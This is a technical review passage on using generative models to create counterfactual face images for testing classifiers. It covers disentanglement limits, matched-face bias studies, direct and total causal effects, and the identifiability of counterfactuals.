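Work from 2026 brings named or separate directions to diffusion models. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, add a concept bottleneck to the network that removes the noise. This layer predicts a list of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", and the rest of the network uses the list to draw the image. To add a smile, the user overwrites one entry with a 1. The method, C-VCE, then combines two estimates of the noise at each step:

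$$\epsilon^{(w)} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c') - w\,\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing).$$

The first estimate uses the edited list $c'$, and the second uses the network's own predictions. The weight $w$ controls the strength of the edit, so raising it from 1 to 5 gives a series of images in which the smile gets broader.

C-VCE uses a mask to confine its edits to the regions that matter most for the requested concept. At each step, it identifies these regions from an external classifier's gradient, edits only where the gradient exceeds a tenth of its maximum, and pulls the rest of the image back towards the original. Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE at $w = 3$ with L-DVCE, a diffusion method that follows a classifier's gradient. C-VCE flipped slightly fewer labels than L-DVCE, at 98 per cent, but changed the images less, with an average pixel difference of 0.016 against 0.023. At high strength,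 L-DVCE produced white patches and glowing teeth, while C-VCE's smiles continued to change smoothly.

Those measures, and a face-recognition check in which both methods scored about 95 per cent, do not show whether other concepts changed along with the smile. There is some reason to expect that they did, because C-VCE applies one weight to the whole list, as does the ordinary guidance that Xia and colleagues found to amplify off-target attributes. The edited list contains only zeros and ones, whereas the network's predictions lie in between. If the network gives a 65 per cent probability that a face has lipstick and the edited list has a 1 for lipstick, a higher weight may strengthen the lipstick as well as the smile. The mask would not prevent this, because the lips are in the region that it allows to change.

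Another experiment shows how strongly the training data constrain the edits. Oueslati and colleagues used both methods to try to add a beard to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the beard label in 75 per cent of cases. C-VCE flipped it in 1 per cent and usually left the face almost unchanged. When they used C-VCE to make a woman look male, it removed her makeup but kept her long hair, since some men in the data have long hair. They regard this as a strength because the images stay plausible, but it is a weakness for testing output claims. An intervention is supposed to set an attribute regardless of what usually accompanies it, and C-VCE cannot show how a smile classifier responds to a beard on a woman's face if it does not add the beard.

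Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, edit the vector $z$ that an encoder with fixed weights produces from an image, then use a diffusion model to generate an image from the edited vector. For faces, the encoder is CLIP, a widely used image model. Their method, DiDAE, rewrites $z$ as a sum of components along directions $v_k$ at right angles to one another. If labels are available, they rotate the directions to match the labelled attributes as closely as possible. Otherwise, they use the directions along which the vectors vary most.

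DiDAE can reverse the sign of one component, or it can aim for a particular classifier. In the latter case it first approximates the classifier by a linear function of $z$ with weights $w$, and then computes

$$z' = z - \frac{2\, w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\, v_k,$$

which gives $w^\top z' = -w^\top z$. The edited vector lies exactly as far beyond the decision boundary as the original lay in front of it. One calculation replaces a long search, so DiDAE made about 12 face counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE, the strongest method in the comparison.

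The formula can flip the prediction along almost any direction, including irrelevant ones. If $w^\top z = 1.5$ and the classifier depends strongly on the component, with $w^\top v_k = 0.5$, the edit has a length of 6. If the classifier barely depends on it, with $w^\top v_k = 0.05$, the edit has a length of 60 and probably leaves the range of real images. The flip is therefore weak evidence of the attribute's importance, and the distance needed to reach it is a better measure. Bender and Morik use one large jump, but smaller steps along $v_k$ would give a traversal and a response curve.

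All the other components of $z$ remain unchanged, and a separate noise code preserves the background and texture. This is a stricter control than a penalty in a training loss, but it applies to the encoder's description of the image, so the visible effect of changing a component has to be tested. Bender and Morik tested this on synthetic images of a small square, which have four known factors. Without labels, DiDAE separated the brightness of the square from that of the background, but it mixed the horizontal and vertical positions. They point out that two diagonal axes describe a position as well as a horizontal and a vertical one, so requiring axes to be at right angles is not enough to find the attributes that people would name.

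They exclude adversarial changes by counting a flip only if a second network, trained from scratch to imitate the classifier, also changes its answer. They tested the methods on a blond-hair classifier whose training data linked hair colour to gender in 98 per cent of cases. By this count, DiDAE succeeded on 42 per cent of faces, SCE on 92 per cent and three older methods on 12 to 27 per cent. With a linear classifier built on CLIP's own vectors, for which SCE was unsuitable, DiDAE reached 49 per cent and the older methods at most 12 per cent. When both networks change their answers, the flip is unlikely to result from a quirk of one network's weights. However, this check does not detect off-target changes, because if the classifier relies on gender, its imitator probably will too.

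Retraining is a less direct check. Bender and Morik took counterfactuals that had changed the classifier's prediction without changing the relevant attribute, gave them their original labels and added them to the training data. If the edits had altered the shortcut, the retrained classifier should depend on it less. Average accuracy across all combinations of label and shortcut rose from 51 to 92 per cent for the squares, but only from 74 to 78 per cent for blond hair.

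## Whether changing one attribute isolates its effect

Suppose that an investigator moves along a smile direction and the classifier's score rises. The conclusion that the smile raised the score depends on four premises, the first two of which closely follow the working test:

1. The traversal changes the smile by a known amount.
2. Nothing else that $f$ responds to changes, except through the smile.
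3. The images stay within the range where the behaviour of $f$ is of interest.
4. The score changes as the smile changes.

Anyone who can run the classifier can check that the score changes, and the shape of the response curve gives some evidence of why. If the score rises a little at every step for many faces, an isolated adversarial flip is an unlikely explanation, because a pattern that happens to fool the classifier in one picture would not normally return, slightly stronger, in the next. However, a smooth curve could still come from an adversarial pattern that builds up along the traversal. Adding the noise from the earlier linear example in ten equal portions, for instance, would raise the log-odds in a straight line. The curve could also come from a second attribute that changes in step with the smile.

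Latent distance is a poor measure of how much an attribute has changed. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), raters saw a man in one synthetic face that was meant to look like a woman. One remedy is to have several people rate the attribute in every image and plot the classifier's score against their average rating instead of the latent distance.

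The range of attribute values that matters depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a passport-photo system has little interest in a grin wider than any real face could produce. Images near the ends of a traversal may also contain visible faults, and the classifier may respond to those. Discarding images that people rate as fake helps, but the conclusion then applies only to the remaining faces.

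The hardest premise to establish is that nothing else changes.

### Two attributes that change together

Suppose that a smile classifier computes the log-odds of "smiling", also called the logit, as

$$\text{logit} = 0.5 \times \text{smile} + 3 \times \text{makeup}.$$

An investigator who does not know this formula has two traversals, and raters have measured how much each one changes both attributes.

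| Traversal | Smile per step | Makeup per step | Rise in logit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smile" | 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| "Makeup" | 0.2 | 1 | 3.1 |

The response curve of the "smile" traversal is a straight line with a slope of 1.7. The smile contributes only 0.5 of this, and the makeup that comes with it contributes the other 1.2. To separate them, let $a$ be the effect of one unit of smile and $b$ the effect of one unit of makeup. The two slopes give

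$$a + 0.4b = 1.7, \qquad 0.2a + b = 3.1.$$

Substituting $b = 3.1 - 0.2a$ into the first equation gives $0.92a = 0.46$, so $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$.

This works only if the effects are linear, so that a unit of smile adds the same amount for every face. If makeup mattered only on smiling faces, no single value of $b$ would be correct.

The calculation also assumes that no unmeasured attribute contributes to the slopes. Suppose that earrings add 2 to the logit per unit of size, and that each step of the "makeup" traversal enlarges them by 0.5. The slope of that traversal becomes 4.1, and the same equations now give about 0.07 for the smile and 4.09 for makeup. The smile's estimated effect falls almost to zero, even though the "smile" traversal doesn't change the earrings.

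Finally, the two traversals must mix the attributes in clearly different proportions. If the "makeup" traversal raised the smile by 2.4 per unit of makeup, the proportions would be almost the same in both. An error of 0.1 in the measured slope of the "smile" traversal would then shift the estimate of $a$ by 2.5, five times the true effect.

### Why someone has to supply labels

If each latent coordinate controlled one attribute, the investigator could skip this calculation. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, and many have tried to learn one from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

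Their theorem concerns a latent vector $z$ with at least two coordinates that are statistically independent, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such vector there are infinitely many invertible functions $g$, from the latent space to itself, for which $g(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ and

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

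A generator's input coordinates can be mixed so that every new coordinate depends on every old one but the statistics stay the same. For example, suppose $z_1$ controls the smile and $z_2$ the makeup, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The mixtures $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are too. A generator that receives the mixtures and unmixes them before drawing will produce the same faces with the same frequencies, so we cannot tell from the faces alone which pair is disentangled.

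Locatello and colleagues proved this only for independent coordinates, though they expect a similar result for others. They add that learning might still succeed in practice if real images have a structure that matches a method's built-in assumptions. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven simple image collections with known factors, using six methods, six settings for each and 50 random seeds. The seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

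For a traversal, the theorem means that a direction found without labels may mix attributes, whatever method produced it. Having labels only for smiling does not solve this, because many directions make a face smile more and most of them also change something else. Finding the direction that changes only the smile also requires labels for the attributes that should stay the same.

### Right angles in latent space

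Perpendicular latent directions, such as those in DiDAE, do not by themselves ensure that each direction changes only one attribute, because perpendicularity does not constrain how the generator turns latent codes into images. For example, a generator could have two latent coordinates, where a step along the first axis is the "smile" traversal from the table and a step along the second is the "makeup" traversal. The axes are perpendicular, but a step along either one changes both attributes.

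In this generator, the direction that changes only the smile is $(1, -0.4)$. Moving along it changes makeup by $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$ and the smile by $1 - 0.08 = 0.92$. The direction that changes only makeup is $(-0.2, 1)$. The two directions meet at an angle of about 123 degrees, so requiring them to be perpendicular would have excluded the correct answer.

The orthogonalisation that Balakrishnan and colleagues use avoids this mistake. They make the direction of travel for one attribute perpendicular to the attribute vectors of all the others. In the example, makeup rises by 0.4 along one axis and by 1 along the other, so its attribute vector is $(0.4, 1)$, and $(1, -0.4)$ is perpendicular to it. In general, they start from the attribute vector $n_j$ and subtract the part of it that the other attribute vectors can account for. The result is a direction $v_j$ with

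$$\langle v_j, n_k \rangle = 0 \quad \text{for every } k \neq j.$$

Moving along $v_j$ then leaves the *predicted* value of every other attribute on the list unchanged. The actual values can still change, because a linear model only approximates how a generator renders makeup or age. The method does not constrain attributes not on the list.

A related test suggests that side effects can persist even when directions are nearly orthogonal. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) studied directions for concepts inside image-recognition models rather than generators. They removed a concept by subtracting the part of an image's representation that lay along its direction, then checked whether the model became worse at classifying images that had never contained the concept. Directions from a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, separated concepts best and were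 closest to orthogonal. Removing concepts along them still made the model somewhat worse at classifying those images, often more so than a competing method did.

### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues used orthogonalisation to test whether skin colour was the cause of a well-known disparity in gender classification. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had reported in 2018 that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. Their test images, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, were portraits from the websites of six parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers on different photo collections, and both showed the same pattern on a replica of the benchmark.

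They answered with *transects*, grids of synthetic faces in which a different attribute changes along each axis. They made them as follows:

1. They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, collected human ratings of each one, and fitted a linear model to find each attribute vector $n_k$. They avoided automatic labels, because a labelling network might confuse the very attributes they wanted to separate.
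2. They took a random latent point and moved it to a nearby point $z_0$ that their linear models placed on the boundary for every attribute in the grid, for instance between male and female.
3. From there they stepped in every combination of directions and drew the faces
$$G\Big(z_0 + \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\langle v_k, n_k\rangle}\, v_k\Big),$$
where $c_k$ is the intended level of attribute $k$ and $v_k$ is its orthogonalised direction, scaled to length 1.
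4. They collected new ratings of every face in the grid.

Without orthogonalisation, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Orthogonalisation largely removed this side effect. It made little visible difference to changes in skin colour, because the skin-colour direction was already nearly perpendicular to the other attribute vectors.

The main experiment used 1,000 grids of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on seven attributes and on how fake it looked. Including the first 5,000 faces, there were 13,000 images and 520,000 ratings. For most attributes, the typical spread between raters was about a tenth of the scale. Balakrishnan and colleagues then discarded faces that looked fake or had an ambiguous skin colour, hair length or gender. They also removed children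 and teenagers, since the parliamentary portraits show only adults. This left 5,335 of the 8,000 faces.

Synthetic people have no gender of their own, so a classifier made an error when it disagreed with the raters. To adjust for side effects that remained, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the errors:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

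Each of the 17 variables $x_j$ is 1 if the raters placed the face in category $j$, such as "dark skin" or "beard", and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much that category changes the log-odds of an error when the other variables stay the same. This works like the smile and makeup example, but with thousands of faces that have different mixtures of attributes instead of two equations.

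Balakrishnan and colleagues give three conditions for reading such a coefficient causally. The equation must fit the data reasonably well, include every relevant attribute, and leave out attributes that $x_j$ influences, since their coefficients would include part of its effect. The last condition applies only when estimating total effects.

The results differed sharply from those for the portraits. Skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, whereas facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects. Errors were more common for women with short hair than with longer hair, but hair length made almost no difference for men.

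The results probably disagree because skin colour and hair length are correlated in the portraits, where almost no light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that tends to judge gender by hair length would therefore appear biased against dark-skinned women. Judging by the portraits, the remedy would be to add dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas judging by the grids, it would be to add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

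The experiment does not rule out higher error rates for dark-skinned women. A classifier that does worse on short hair will misclassify them more often in a population where they are more likely to wear their hair short. The portraits measure that disparity for one population, and the grids test its possible causes. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only their own two classifiers, so their result does not establish what caused the commercial systems' errors.

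The regression can adjust only for attributes that the raters recorded. Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, which probably explains why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men. The raters had recorded facial hair, so the regression could adjust for it. But after collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings may help a classifier recognise dark-skinned women, which could have offset a real effect of skin colour. The finding that skin colour hardly matters is therefore less secure than the size of the study suggests.

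### From single faces to pairs

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the approach to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They made six versions of each of 100 random faces, one for every combination of two genders and three racial groups. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of all 600 versions in the same way, which gave 10,200 images. From these they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two different people.

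A synthetic face has no real identity, so the correct answer again had to come from human judgement. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. Of the study's 555,000 annotations, 432,000 are these pair ratings and the rest are ratings of single faces.

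All three recognition models tested had their lowest error rates on white faces, and one did particularly badly on Black women when the pose varied. Pose and expression affected the models more than age and lighting did.

In one respect, Liang and colleagues' study is weaker than its predecessor. It found its directions for race and gender using labels from an automatic classifier, a practice Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can change other attributes too, especially when several edits are combined. Race also covers skin colour, face shape and much else, so an effect of "race" does not show which of these features mattered.

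The human ratings may also be biased. People recognise faces from their own group more easily than others, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. If raters mistook two similar-looking Black women for one person, a model that correctly told them apart would be marked wrong. The ratings showed no such difference between groups, which is reassuring, but they could be compared only with the identity each image was meant to show. Raters might also have relied on hairstyle, since faces from the same starting point often share one. Removing the hair from the images gave similar trends.

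### Newer image editors

Recent work has replaced or supplemented the GAN. In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj (2025) used a GAN and a diffusion model to generate 10,000 faces with controlled pose, lighting and expression. He attributed 42 per cent of the remaining bias in face recognition to lighting. An automatic check accepted 98 per cent of the faces as realistic, and human reviewers accepted 89 per cent. These figures support the premise about range. Attributing bias to lighting also requires that nothing else changed with it, and a face can still look real after an unintended change.

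Many current image editors follow written instructions, so investigators can start from real photographs. But according to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), a written prompt does not specify how attributes depend on each other. The model instead relies on correlations in its training data, and even a minor edit can cause spurious changes.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, measured some of these changes. They took 48 photographs of people at work and used Google's Nano Banana Pro to produce ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two genders. Their prompt included instructions to preserve the expression, apparent age, clothing, pose and background. They showed the 480 images to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.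 When asked to choose between two versions of the same photograph, the models tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as more comfortable to approach.

Chen and colleagues checked three possible side effects:

- **Changes outside the face.** The average difference between images was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it.
- **Changes of expression.** In 12.1 per cent of the images, the expression differed from the most common one for that photograph. Without these images, the group differences in who seemed comfortable to approach hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of results.
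- **Faces that no longer matched the body.** The gender gap in estimated salaries was 0.129 for all images and 0.112 for those whose new gender matched the original person's.

Discarding the images with a changed expression is a simple alternative to regression that does not assume linear effects. However, it catches only changes that someone thought to look for, and sorting faces into "smile", "neutral" and "serious" misses a slightly broader smile. Chen and colleagues accept that small changes in apparent age, hair or expression may remain, so they present their results as differences under one editing procedure and advise against a strict causal reading.

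### What human raters miss

Raters can report only what they can see, and they usually answer only the questions an investigator asks. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) found an example using an enlarged version of Liang and colleagues' set of faces. They tested how strongly CLIP associates a face with words such as "friendly" or "competent", and smiling affected these associations more than age did.

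But the smile edits had also slightly changed the images' average brightness, which the earlier raters had not assessed. Hausladen and colleagues rescaled the pixel values to remove the difference, and the results barely changed. They also found that backgrounds tended to be slightly darker in the female versions and clothing slightly darker in the male ones, by up to about 4 per cent. A computer can measure such shifts far more precisely than a person can, but only if someone thinks to check for them.

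Patterns too faint to see, like the noise in the linear example, are a more serious problem in principle. If a generator added such a pattern whenever it drew a smile, and the pattern grew with the smile, the response curve would be smooth. Raters would not record the pattern, so a regression would attribute its effect to the smile.

How likely an edit is to leave traces that the classifier responds to depends on the generator. A generator trained without the target classifier might leave them only by accident. The risk is greater with Progressive Exaggeration or StylEx, whose generators learn from the classifier. A useful control is to make edits of similar size that change none of the rated attributes. If these also change the score, the classifier is responding to something the raters missed. Comparing photographs of real people with and without a smile would avoid using a generator, but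 lighting and pose would vary too.

Another option is to adjust for features that nobody has named. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) tried this on more than 9,000 photographs of protests. People had rated the photographs taken at night as more violent, but these also contained more fire, smoke and police. Imai and Nakamura had the diffusion model Stable Diffusion redraw each photograph from 16,384 numbers, and kept those numbers. They trained a neural network to condense them into a short summary of the other features that predict perceived violence. Adjusting the comparison between night and day for that summary reduced the estimated effect of night by more than half.

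An investigator could do the same with a classifier's scores instead of human ratings. Imai and Nakamura expected a small effect, because one can turn night into day without changing how violent the scene is, but the true size is unknown. Their method also requires photographs in which the features occur separately. If every night photograph showed a fire and no daytime photograph did, the adjustment could not separate the effect of the fire from that of the dark.

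## When one attribute influences another

Suppose an editor makes a bald man of 70 look 30 to find out how age affects a classifier's score. Many men lose their hair as they get older, so the editor has to decide whether the younger face should have hair. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) argue that whatever the edited attribute influences must change with it, and they criticise Denton and colleagues for ignoring such dependencies. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) instead measure how a concept affects the output when everything else stays the same. The first approach measures the total effect and the second measures the direct effect. These two effects differed for the smile and the creased eyes, and which one matters depends on the question.

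### Direct and total effects

Let $f(a, b)$ be the score of a picture of this man with age $a$ and hair $b$, when nothing else in the picture changes. Let $B_a$ be the hair he has at age $a$. For an edit that changes his age from $a$ to $a'$,

$$\text{direct effect} = f(a', B_a) - f(a, B_a), \qquad \text{total effect} = f(a', B_{a'}) - f(a, B_a).$$

The direct effect is measured with his hair unchanged, and the total effect with the hair he would have had at the new age.

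The two can have opposite signs. Suppose that a smile classifier computes

$$f = 0.4 + 0.2\,Y - 0.3\,H,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a young face and $H$ is 1 for a full head of hair. (The negative weight might come from training photographs in which most of the bald men were smiling.) The man of 70 scores 0.4. If the editor makes him younger but leaves him bald, he scores 0.6, which is enough to flip the label at a threshold of 0.5. If his hair comes back as well, he scores 0.3. The direct effect of youth is +0.2 and its total effect is −0.1.

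An engineer who wants to know what the classifier responds to needs the direct effect. Someone who wants to know whether the man would have had a different result at 30 needs the total effect, because at 30 he would still have had his hair.

The total effect also depends on when this particular man lost his hair. If he had been bald since his early twenties, his hair would not come back, and the total effect would also be +0.2. A total effect therefore combines a claim about the classifier's output with a claim about the person's attributes, and the photograph alone may not be enough to verify the claim about attributes.

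Direct effects have a drawback too. Young bald men are rare, so the classifier may behave oddly on their pictures.

### Abduction, action and prediction

The standard way to work out what would have followed for one individual has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, makes them easy to follow because researchers wrote its equations themselves. In the version that Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, use, the thickness $T$ of the stroke influences its brightness $I$:

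$$I := 64 + 191 \cdot \operatorname{logistic}(2T - 5 + 0.5\,U), \qquad \operatorname{logistic}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The noise $U$ averages 0. For a digit with a thickness of 2 and a brightness of 136, we can ask how bright it would have been with a thickness of 3.

1. **Abduction** recovers the noise. With $U = 0$, a digit of thickness 2 would have a brightness of 115, so this one is unusually bright. Solving the equation gives $U \approx 1$.
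2. **Action** deletes the equation for thickness and sets $T := 3$.
3. **Prediction** recomputes everything that depends on thickness, with the noise from the first step. The brightness rises to 220.

With $U = 0$ the brightness would have risen only to 204, so the digit stays brighter than usual for its thickness. If the investigator had changed the brightness instead, the thickness would have stayed at 2, because brightness does not influence thickness here.

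Nobody knows the equations for photographs of faces, so a model has to learn them. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, trace this approach to the deep structural causal models of Pawlowski and colleagues, which have a separate network for each variable. The networks for attributes are invertible, so running them backwards recovers the noise. The image needs an encoder, which estimates a latent vector from the picture and its attributes.

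If the image model is an autoencoder, it can also preserve detail that the latent vector misses. From the latent vector and the attributes, the decoder predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every pixel. It then makes new predictions, $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$, for the changed attributes, and the new pixel value is

$$x^* = \mu^* + \frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma}\,(x - \mu).$$

For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 0.62 and the decoder predicts 0.60. If the decoder predicts 0.40 for the changed attributes, with the same spread, the pixel's new value is 0.42. The edit preserves the deviation of 0.02, which might belong to a freckle. In a GAN, by contrast, all information about the original has to pass through the latent vector.

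These models assume that the causal graph is correct, that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables, and that the noise can be recovered from the data.

### Testing an "attractive" classifier

ImageCFGen, the method in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, follows the same steps with a GAN and an encoder. The user supplies the causal graph, and the method learns the equations between attributes from labelled data. If $a$ is the list of original attributes and $a_c$ is the list after the intervention and its consequences, the counterfactual image is

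$$x_c = G(E(x, a),\, a_c).$$

Its developers tested a classifier trained to predict CelebA's "attractive" label. They sampled 10,000 test photographs and, for each edit, left out those that already had the attribute. They measured bias as the share of images whose label flipped to "attractive" minus the share whose label flipped the other way.

| Edit | Labels flipped | Share of flips to "attractive" | Bias |
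|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 59% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 94% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 74% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94% | 0.164 |
| Brighter photograph | 19.2% | 50% | −0.001 |

Adding pale skin raised the bias by 0.09 to 0.14, depending on the hair colour. Brightening the whole photograph flipped just as many labels, but equally often in each direction, so overall brightness is an unlikely explanation. People asked to pick the edited face from pairs of redrawn and edited faces were right 5.15 times out of 10 on average, so the edited faces looked no more artificial than the redrawn ones. The edit could still have changed something besides the skin.

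In the graph for these edits, no attribute influences another, so direct and total effects are the same. For age, the developers added arrows from youth to grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses. Making young faces old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old faces young gave 0.087. These are total effects if the graph is right. The developers don't report the same edits with hair and glasses held fixed, so the classifier's preference for youth might come from wrinkles, glasses or both.

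They also retrained the classifier with a penalty for scoring a redrawn image and its counterfactual differently. The bias for brown hair and pale skin fell from 0.154 to 0.012, while accuracy stayed at about 82 per cent. However, the same generator made the images for retraining and for measuring the result. The classifier may therefore have stopped responding to ImageCFGen's version of pale skin while still responding to real pale skin.

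### How well image models carry out the steps

Melistas and colleagues compared three kinds of image model on digits, brain scans and small CelebA faces: a GAN, an ordinary variational autoencoder, and a hierarchical one with many layers of latent variables. They used four criteria:

- **Composition:** the image should stay the same when the model skips the action step and changes nothing. This measures the redrawing error.
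- **Effectiveness:** the attributes in the new image should have the values that the intervention and the causal graph imply. Separate networks trained to recognise the attributes check this.
- **Minimality:** the new image should differ from the original no more than the intervention requires. The measure compares distances in a latent space.
- **Realism:** this is the usual criterion, measured by the Fréchet inception distance.

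The table gives results for faces, with a graph in which age and gender influence beards and baldness.

| Criterion | Hierarchical autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition: perceptual distance (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Effectiveness: F1 score for age after changing age (1 = perfect) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Minimality: latent divergence (lower is better) | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
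| Realism: Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 35.7 | 59.4 | 27.9 |

The hierarchical autoencoder did best on most measures across the three datasets. For example, when the researchers asked for a different digit, a classifier recognised that digit in 97 per cent of the hierarchical autoencoder's images, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder and 45 per cent for the GAN.

None of the models correctly handled cases like the bald man who becomes younger. After a change of age, all three had an F1 score of about 0.02 for baldness. Melistas and colleagues attribute the low scores for baldness to the small number of bald people in the training data, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the hierarchical autoencoder scored 0.86 for baldness after a change of gender. The network that recognises baldness could also be at fault.

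The hierarchical autoencoder's effectiveness scores should also be interpreted with some caution. At first the requested attributes had little influence on its images of faces, so Melistas and colleagues fine-tuned it with attribute predictors. This can cause attribute amplification, which the effectiveness criterion does not penalise. All four criteria also assume that the causal graph is correct, so a model could score well on them even if its graph is wrong about how attributes influence one another in people.

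Melistas and colleagues left diffusion models out of the main comparison because these models offered no straightforward way to recover the noise. Later work, including *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), has begun to address this problem.

### What the data and the graph leave open

Even a perfectly trained model may give the wrong counterfactual, and Pan and Bareinboim prove two impossibility results about this in *Counterfactual Image Editing*. They assume that an image results from labelled attributes, such as age, together with unlabelled factors, and that the labels can be read from the image. They assume nothing about the form of the equations. They study the joint distribution of an image and its counterfactual version under an intervention on some of the labelled attributes.

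- **Images and labels alone:** this distribution is almost never uniquely computable from the distribution of images and labels, however many samples there are.
- **Images, labels and the causal graph:** the distribution is still not identifiable. In other words, there are models that agree with the graph and with all the data but disagree about the counterfactuals.

One of their examples concerns grey hair, which 20 per cent of young people and 40 per cent of old people have. Take a young man without grey hair. Three models fit these figures equally well but give different probabilities that his hair would be grey if he were old:

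| How hair turns grey | Probability of grey hair |
|---|---|
| Age has no effect, but something else influences both age and hair | 0 |
| Some people are grey at any age, and ageing turns others grey | 0.25 |
| Unrelated factors decide who is grey when young and who is grey when old | 0.40 |

A graph with an arrow from age to hair, and no common cause of the two, excludes only the model in which age has no effect, but it limits the answer to between 0.25 and 0.5. Out of 100 people, 80 would not be grey when young, and 40 would be grey when old. At most, all 40 are among those 80, which gives 40/80, or 0.5. At least 20 of the 40 must be among them, because only 20 people would be grey when young, and that gives 20/80, or 0.25.

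Unlabelled features cause a further problem. Suppose half of all people smile, whatever their age. In one model, ageing doesn't change a person's expression. In another, it makes every smiling person neutral and every neutral person smile. The photographs would look the same in both cases, since half of the people would still smile at every age.

These results mean there is no general guarantee that even a good generator shows how a particular person would have looked. Stronger assumptions can restore uniqueness. ImageCFGen, for instance, relies on the assumption that the equations are of a kind that the data determine uniquely, but the same data cannot confirm this.

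The results do not undermine output claims, which do not require a model of how hair turns grey. Averages are also easier to determine than individual cases. Both models in which age affects hair imply that 40 per cent of people would have grey hair if everyone were old. If grey hair lowers a classifier's score by 0.3, making everyone old instead of young lowers the average score by $0.3 \times (0.4 - 0.2) = 0.06$ through the change in hair colour. For the young man without grey hair, the expected fall is between 0.075 and 0.15.

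Pan and Bareinboim also prove that if a model fits the data and respects the graph, its answers about labelled attributes will stay within the limits that the data and the graph allow. These limits can be informative. For example, they consider turning a red 3 with a blue bar above it into a 6, in a set of coloured digits where larger digits are less likely to have the bar. The 6 must stay red, and the bar must disappear with a probability of at least 0.66.

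### Changing earlier conditions instead

An intervention on an effect cuts it off from its causes. If an editor adds a beard to an elderly woman's face by intervention, she remains an elderly woman. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation intact and asks what earlier conditions would have led to the beard. Kladny and colleagues developed a method for this called DeepBC. It recovers the noise values $u$ of the original and looks for the nearest values $u'$ that produce the requested attribute:

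$$\min_{u'} \sum_i d_i(u'_i, u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_S(u') = x^*_S.$$

Here $F_S$ computes the chosen attributes from the noise, $x^*_S$ gives their requested values, and $d_i$ measures the change in each noise value.

Suppose thickness is $u_T$, brightness is $2u_T + u_I$, and the brightness should rise by 5. An intervention sets the brightness directly and leaves the thickness alone. Backtracking could raise $u_I$ by 5, at a squared distance of 25, but raising $u_T$ by 2 and $u_I$ by 1 also gives $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, at a squared distance of only $4 + 1 = 5$. Backtracking uses the smaller change, so the brighter digit is also thicker. For an attribute with no causes in the graph, such as thickness here, both approaches give the same answer.

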